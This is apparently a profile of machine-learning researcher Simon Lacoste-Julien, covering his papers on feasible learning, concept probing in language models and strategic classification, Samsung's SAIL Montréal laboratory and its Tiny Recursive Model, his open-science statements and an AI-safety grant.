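With a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on three examples give them weights of 0, 0 and 0.05. The next update to the model therefore uses only the third example. That example's weight grows until its loss falls below 0.5, then shrinks. Like GAN training, this is a game, here between the model's parameters and the examples' weights.

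Some limits are impossible to meet. One collection of face photographs, for instance, included duplicates labeled with different ages, so no model could predict every label exactly. The weights of such examples grow indefinitely and can disrupt training. A "resilient" version solves this by allowing violations but penalizing them, which in practice means shrinking each weight a little at every step.

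On CIFAR-10, feasible learning with a loss limit of zero reached about 93% accuracy on new images, the same as ordinary training, but its worst loss on those images was 15.5, compared with 12.8 for ordinary training. With a limit of 0.51, the worst loss on the training images was 5.0, almost ten times the limit. The resilient version with strong shrinking cut the worst loss on new images to 7.2 and kept accuracy at 93%.

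The gain was clearer when Ramirez and colleagues tuned two language models on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. On new pairs, the resilient version lowered the worst loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.40 to 2.69, while the average loss rose from 0.395 to 0.424. For the smaller Zephyr model, the worst loss fell from 7.42 to 5.35 and the average rose from 0.402 to 0.457. The method can reduce the worst losses with a modest rise in the average, but it does not do so reliably, and it does not guarantee that a trained model stays within the limit.

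The algorithm needs little extra computation. It stores one additional number per training example, 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and otherwise does about the same work per step as ordinary training. Tuning is the greater burden, since users have to choose the limit, the step size for the weights and, in the resilient version, the penalty for violations. Ramirez and colleagues write that finding a good penalty may take extensive tuning.

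### Reading concepts inside language models

Lacoste-Julien co-authored two papers from 2026 that bear on AI safety in different ways. Neither is a statement of his personal views on AI risk.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied ways to identify which concepts a language model is representing, a task they call crucial for safe and reliable deployment. When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activation vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that detects one concept by computing a weighted sum of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and an encoder that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept.

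Both methods run into difficulty when a model packs more concepts into its activations than there are numbers in the list. If only a few concepts are active at once, it is still possible to recover them, but a weighted sum may not be enough. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that about 920 numbers are enough for nonlinear methods, while linear ones need about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096. (The estimates leave out constant factors, so they are only rough.)

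The main experiments used simulated activations and tested new combinations of familiar concepts. In a simple case, the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but the test combines 1 with 3. A probe for concept 1 can do well in training by relying partly on signs of concept 2 and then fail on the test.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared probes and sparse autoencoders with sparse coding, which solves a new optimization problem for each activation instead of using a trained encoder. Given the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the dictionary, it was more accurate than the probe with up to 500 concepts (92% to 83%), but less accurate with more. The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probes. Replacing their encoders with sparse coding did not help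 much, which suggests that the main problem was their learned dictionaries.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text classification tasks, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy with activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6% for the probe and 94.6% for the sparse autoencoder. With the smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding led by less than 0.2 percentage points. None of these tasks tested new combinations of concepts, so the paper demonstrates the failure described in its subtitle only in simulations. The probe also beat the sparse autoencoder on Gemma, so the results give little reason to stop using probes on real models.

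### Classifiers that people try to game

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier. In the paper's example, a bank uses income and education to predict who will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education is only correlated with repayment because both depend on social background. Applicants who raise their income therefore become more likely to repay, but those who add a qualification may get the loan without any change in how likely they are to repay it.

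Góis and colleagues proved that a classifier using only causal features can make no errors after applicants have adapted. Its threshold is set so high that everyone who reaches it will repay. This requires that hidden factors matter only within a limited range of incomes, and that all applicants in this range are able to make the effort needed to rise above it. If hidden factors matter at every income, errors remain, but the classifier's expected loss stays bounded. A classifier that also uses features like education has no such bound.

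"Alignment" here concerns the interests of the bank and its applicants, not whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Incentives are aligned if applicants are, on average, no worse off when the bank starts to take their reactions into account. Applicants lose if they care only about getting the loan, because the bank becomes stricter, but they can gain if they also care about the cost of defaulting later.

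For example, suppose a loan is worth 10 points to an applicant. Out of every 100 applicants, the stricter rule leads 20 who would have defaulted to improve and repay, and turns away 10 others who would have defaulted. The extra effort lowers applicants' welfare by 100 points in total. Applicants gain on average if each default does them more than (100 + 10 × 10)/30, or about 6.7, points of harm. That is less than the loan is worth, so the stricter rule can benefit applicants even when they would be better off defaulting on a loan than not getting one.

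The experiments agree with the theory, but the main ones use simulated people with only two features. When these people could make larger changes than the classifier had anticipated, the causal classifier stayed accurate, unlike the one that also used the non-causal feature. Another test took its features from real data but simulated the rest. The simulated applicants know the bank's rule and respond to it optimally, which real applicants may not do. A real bank would also first have to find out which features are causal.

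## Samsung's Montréal laboratory and his public statements

Since January 2019 Lacoste-Julien has also run SAIL Montréal, the Montréal laboratory of Samsung's long-term research arm, SAIT. Samsung had been working with Yoshua Bengio of Mila on deep learning since 2014, and by 2019 the collaboration had led to three journal papers, according to Samsung.

### How the laboratory began

Evertiq's *Samsung launches AI lab in Montreal, Canada* reports that SAIT first set up the laboratory at Université de Montréal. BetaKit's *Samsung opens second Montreal-based AI lab, moves into Mila* dates the announcement to August 2017. Lacoste-Julien's first research contract with SAIT started in February 2017, almost two years before he became the laboratory's part-time director, with the rank of vice-president.

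In June 2019 the laboratory officially moved into 2,000 square feet inside Mila, where almost 350 researchers already worked. Samsung planned to have about 20 of its own researchers in Montréal within five years. It also intended to send staff from its chip business and to train AI researchers at the laboratory.

Samsung had another laboratory in the city with a very similar name, the Samsung AI Centre Montréal. Under Gregory Dudek, it worked mainly on robotics and connected objects (devices that exchange data over a network).

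Samsung and Mila described SAIL Montréal's aims differently in two 2019 announcements. Samsung's release lists unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels), GANs and AI that runs on the user's device instead of a server. It also presents the laboratory as a way to make Samsung more competitive in system semiconductors, the chips that process data rather than store it. Mila's announcement lists voice recognition, machine translation and understanding written language.

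The two lists can be reconciled. Both came from Samsung, since Mila credits its text to the company's laboratory, and one mostly lists methods while the other lists uses. Lacoste-Julien connected the two in an interview for MobileSyrup's *Samsung opens AI Lab in Montreal in partnership with local research centre*, saying the laboratory would develop new algorithms for "structured data such as speech recognition and machine translation". That is close to the structured prediction he had worked on since Berkeley.

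His later papers with the laboratory's scientists fit neither list closely. Between 2021 and 2023, Lacoste-Julien published with Reza Babanezhad, Damien Scieur and Aristide Baratin on optimization, causal models and how neural networks learn, but not on speech or translation. The papers do fit the broader goal that Sungwoo Hwang, SAIT's deputy head, set for the laboratory in 2019, which was to help redefine AI theory and deep learning algorithms over the next ten years.

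### Samsung's research contracts

Lacoste-Julien's 2023 CV lists three research contracts with SAIT, worth about $13.0 million in total. The yearly averages below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 to December 2019 | $3,962,400 | $1.36 million |
| September 2020 to August 2023 | $5,213,000 | $1.74 million |
| November 2023 to August 2025 | $3,840,000 | $2.09 million |

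The Samsung contracts total about six times the $2.15 million in grants and awards on which Lacoste-Julien was principal investigator. But he was only a co-investigator on the contracts, and he does not give his own share. They are probably separate from the laboratory's budget, since he lists them with his university grants and the first began before he was director.

It is unclear whether Samsung signed another contract after August 2025, but the laboratory continued. One of its researchers published its best-known paper that October, and in November 2026 Mila still listed Lacoste-Julien as the laboratory's director.

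### Holding both posts

Lacoste-Julien's university group and the Samsung laboratory share a building and some of their researchers. Seven of the 14 people listed under "Current Students" on his Mila profile are visiting researchers from SAIT. Three people he supervised also became research scientists at the laboratory, Baratin after a doctorate with him, and Babanezhad and Scieur after working there as his postdocs.

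He also recruits for the laboratory through the academic community. In a December 2019 notice, *Multiple Research Scientist Positions at Samsung SAIT AI Lab Montreal, within Mila!* (Lacoste-Julien, 2019), he offered permanent posts and invited candidates to meet him at that week's NeurIPS conference. He signed it with both his Samsung and university titles. Since 2021, he has helped lead Mila, the institute that houses the laboratory, as its associate scientific director.

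Colleret and Gingras (2020), who study the history of science and technology at Université du Québec à Montréal, criticise arrangements of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*. They argue that a small group of researchers and entrepreneurs advises governments on AI and then benefits from the spending. They list 20 researchers affiliated with Mila who received CIFAR chairs in 2018 and 2019, nine of whom had company affiliations, including Lacoste-Julien with Samsung. They find it "curious" that public money seems to support research in some of the world's richest companies. CIFAR classed Lacoste-Julien's chair as "retention", meaning that it was supposed to keep him in Canada, but Colleret and Gingras write that claims of a brain drain are often impossible to verify.

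Their list shows who had a company post but doesn't show where the chair money went. In Lacoste-Julien's case, the known payments came from Samsung and were far larger than the $1.22 million for his chair. Public support can still help a company laboratory in other ways. In *Less is More* (October 2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau thanks Mila and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs computing services for researchers, for computing resources and technical help.

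### The Tiny Recursive Model

That paper introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a neural network for solving puzzles with only about 7 million parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of SAIL Montréal is the paper's sole author. Lacoste-Julien directed the laboratory at the time, but TRM is not his work. He and Jolicoeur-Martineau had co-authored a 2020 paper about training methods for games between models.

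TRM became known for its results on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows at least two pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, was solved by at least two members of the public.

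A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so one early mistake can spoil the rest. TRM drafts the whole answer and then revises it. It stores two sets of numbers, one for its current answer and one for working notes. The network updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the old notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer once. It goes through this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. That makes up to 336 passes through the same two layers, so TRM can do a long computation with very few parameters.

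The design simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 2025 system with two networks and 27 million parameters. HRM's developers justified its structure partly by analogy with the brain. They also trained the networks using only the last two of every six steps, assuming that the networks' internal values had settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the values had probably not settled, and trained TRM using every step of a full cycle instead.

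Training TRM through the full cycle instead of only the end of it made the most difference, raising its accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using one network instead of two raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.4%. A version with four layers and fewer repetitions reached only 79.5%. With just 1,000 Sudokus to train on, the larger network probably overfitted, learning details of those puzzles that did not help with new ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting also explains why repetition works better than a bigger network, but has no theory to support this.

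The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each system solved. Self-attention lets a network relate every part of its input to every other part.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with self-attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without self-attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
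| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4, thinking mode | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

TRM beat several large language models on ARC-AGI with a tiny fraction of their parameters, though Grok 4 scored much higher. The comparison favours TRM in some ways. The language models were general-purpose systems, while each version of TRM learned only one kind of puzzle. For ARC-AGI, Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by recolouring, turning or shifting the grids, and took the most common answer across the variants. The ARC-AGI scores are for published puzzles, but the competition's organisers accept records only on unreleased ones.

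The version of TRM without self-attention did best on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes. TRM gives only one answer to each question, so it does not suit tasks with many good answers. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four processors, which is little hardware by the standards of large models.

ARC Prize (2025), which runs a yearly competition on the tests, chose the paper from 90 submissions for its $50,000 first-place paper award. A separate prize for the highest score went to the team NVARC, which solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a system that included components based on TRM.

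Other systems have since scored far above TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro by the company Poetiq had reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. TRM is now interesting mainly because it scored well for its size.

### The promise of open research

Lacoste-Julien's clearest public statements are about how the laboratory should share its work. When it moved into Mila, he described it as "a corporate lab nested within Mila's academic ecosystem" and called the arrangement a world's first. He said all its research would follow an open science model so that society as a whole could benefit.

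Lacoste-Julien promised MobileSyrup that the laboratory would work openly with others instead of "behind closed doors" and publish its research where anyone could read it. He objected to journals such as *Nature* that charge for access, because some people cannot afford to read them.

Many machine learning researchers shared this view. The field's main conferences already made their papers free to read. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where he is an action editor, began in 2001, when editors of a subscription journal resigned to start a free one. Promising the same openness for a company laboratory was unusual, because a company might have commercial reasons to keep results secret.

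The laboratory has continued to describe itself in these terms. In his 2019 hiring notice, he called it an "academic-style research lab" for improving fundamental understanding of deep learning. On a page for ICML 2023, SAIL Montreal (2023) gave its mission as "open fundamental research" with SAIT and Mila, and linked to its accepted papers. TRM is consistent with that mission, since ARC Prize states that all the winning papers and solutions of 2025 are open-source. These examples show that the laboratory publishes some of its research, but they cannot show that it publishes all of it, because work that Samsung kept private would leave no public trace.

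The interview also shows some of what he expected from AI in 2019. His example of language understanding was a computer that could read a press release and work out who the main people were and what they were doing, a task language models now do routinely.

### Public talks, ethics and AI safety

Little is on record about Lacoste-Julien's views on the risks of AI. He has spoken at public events, attended a discussion of AI ethics and shared a grant for AI safety research, but the available accounts of these do not include his opinions on risk.

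In 2018 Lacoste-Julien gave a talk called "Éléments de contexte pour l'Intelligence Artificielle" ("Background on artificial intelligence") at a public workshop for the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI that Université de Montréal developed with the public. He gave talks with the same title at a school event that year and at a 2019 forum on how organisations should face a "fourth industrial revolution", so the talk was probably a general introduction to AI. His CV does not show that he helped to write the declaration.

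He has given similar introductions to other audiences outside the field. In 2017 he spoke about machine learning and big data at the congress of the CSN, a Quebec trade union confederation, and he gave several talks at Montréal colleges between 2016 and 2019. In the title of a 2018 talk to the university's mathematics club, he called the Occam bound "the most fundamental principle" of the epistemology of science. Roughly, this result in learning theory guarantees that a simple rule that fits the data will also do well on new cases, and the guarantee weakens as the rule gets more complicated.

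On 4 May 2019 he was one of 24 participants in a CIFAR round table on AI ethics. The others included Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Jack Clark of OpenAI, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell of Google. They discussed bias, fake content and the ethical design of machine learning. CIFAR's participant list gives his affiliations with the university, Mila and CIFAR but not Samsung, where he had been a director for four months.

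CIFAR's summary raises concerns about military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising, and warns against "wild speculations" about good or bad effects. It also warns that generative models can produce fakes that are increasingly hard to detect, which bears on Lacoste-Julien's own work on GANs. It recommends that junior researchers should not be afraid to raise ethical problems at their company or government agency, and that engineering schools should update how they teach ethics. The summary is collective and attributes none of these points to a particular participant, so it is not evidence of what Lacoste-Julien thought or said.

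The grant is his most direct link to AI safety before his two related papers of 2026. In July 2017, the US funder Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for Mila to study potential risks from advanced AI (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators at Université de Montréal, and $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Open Philanthropy wanted more technical research on AI safety and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Some of its advisers had reservations about Bengio's plans, but it let him choose the projects.

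On his CV, Lacoste-Julien lists himself as a co-investigator on an Open Philanthropy grant of $2,107,000 from July 2017 to June 2020. This amount matches neither the whole grant nor the university's share, probably because he gives it in Canadian dollars. At about 1.32 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, close to the exchange rate in those years, the university's $1.6 million comes to $2.1 million. The grant's length is less clear, because Open Philanthropy describes it as lasting four years but also writes that it would end in 2020, which fits the three years on his CV.

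Open Philanthropy bases its account of the research on talks with Bengio and mentions Lacoste-Julien only as one of Mila's leaders. He took part in the grant, but it is unclear what safety research, if any, he did with the money.
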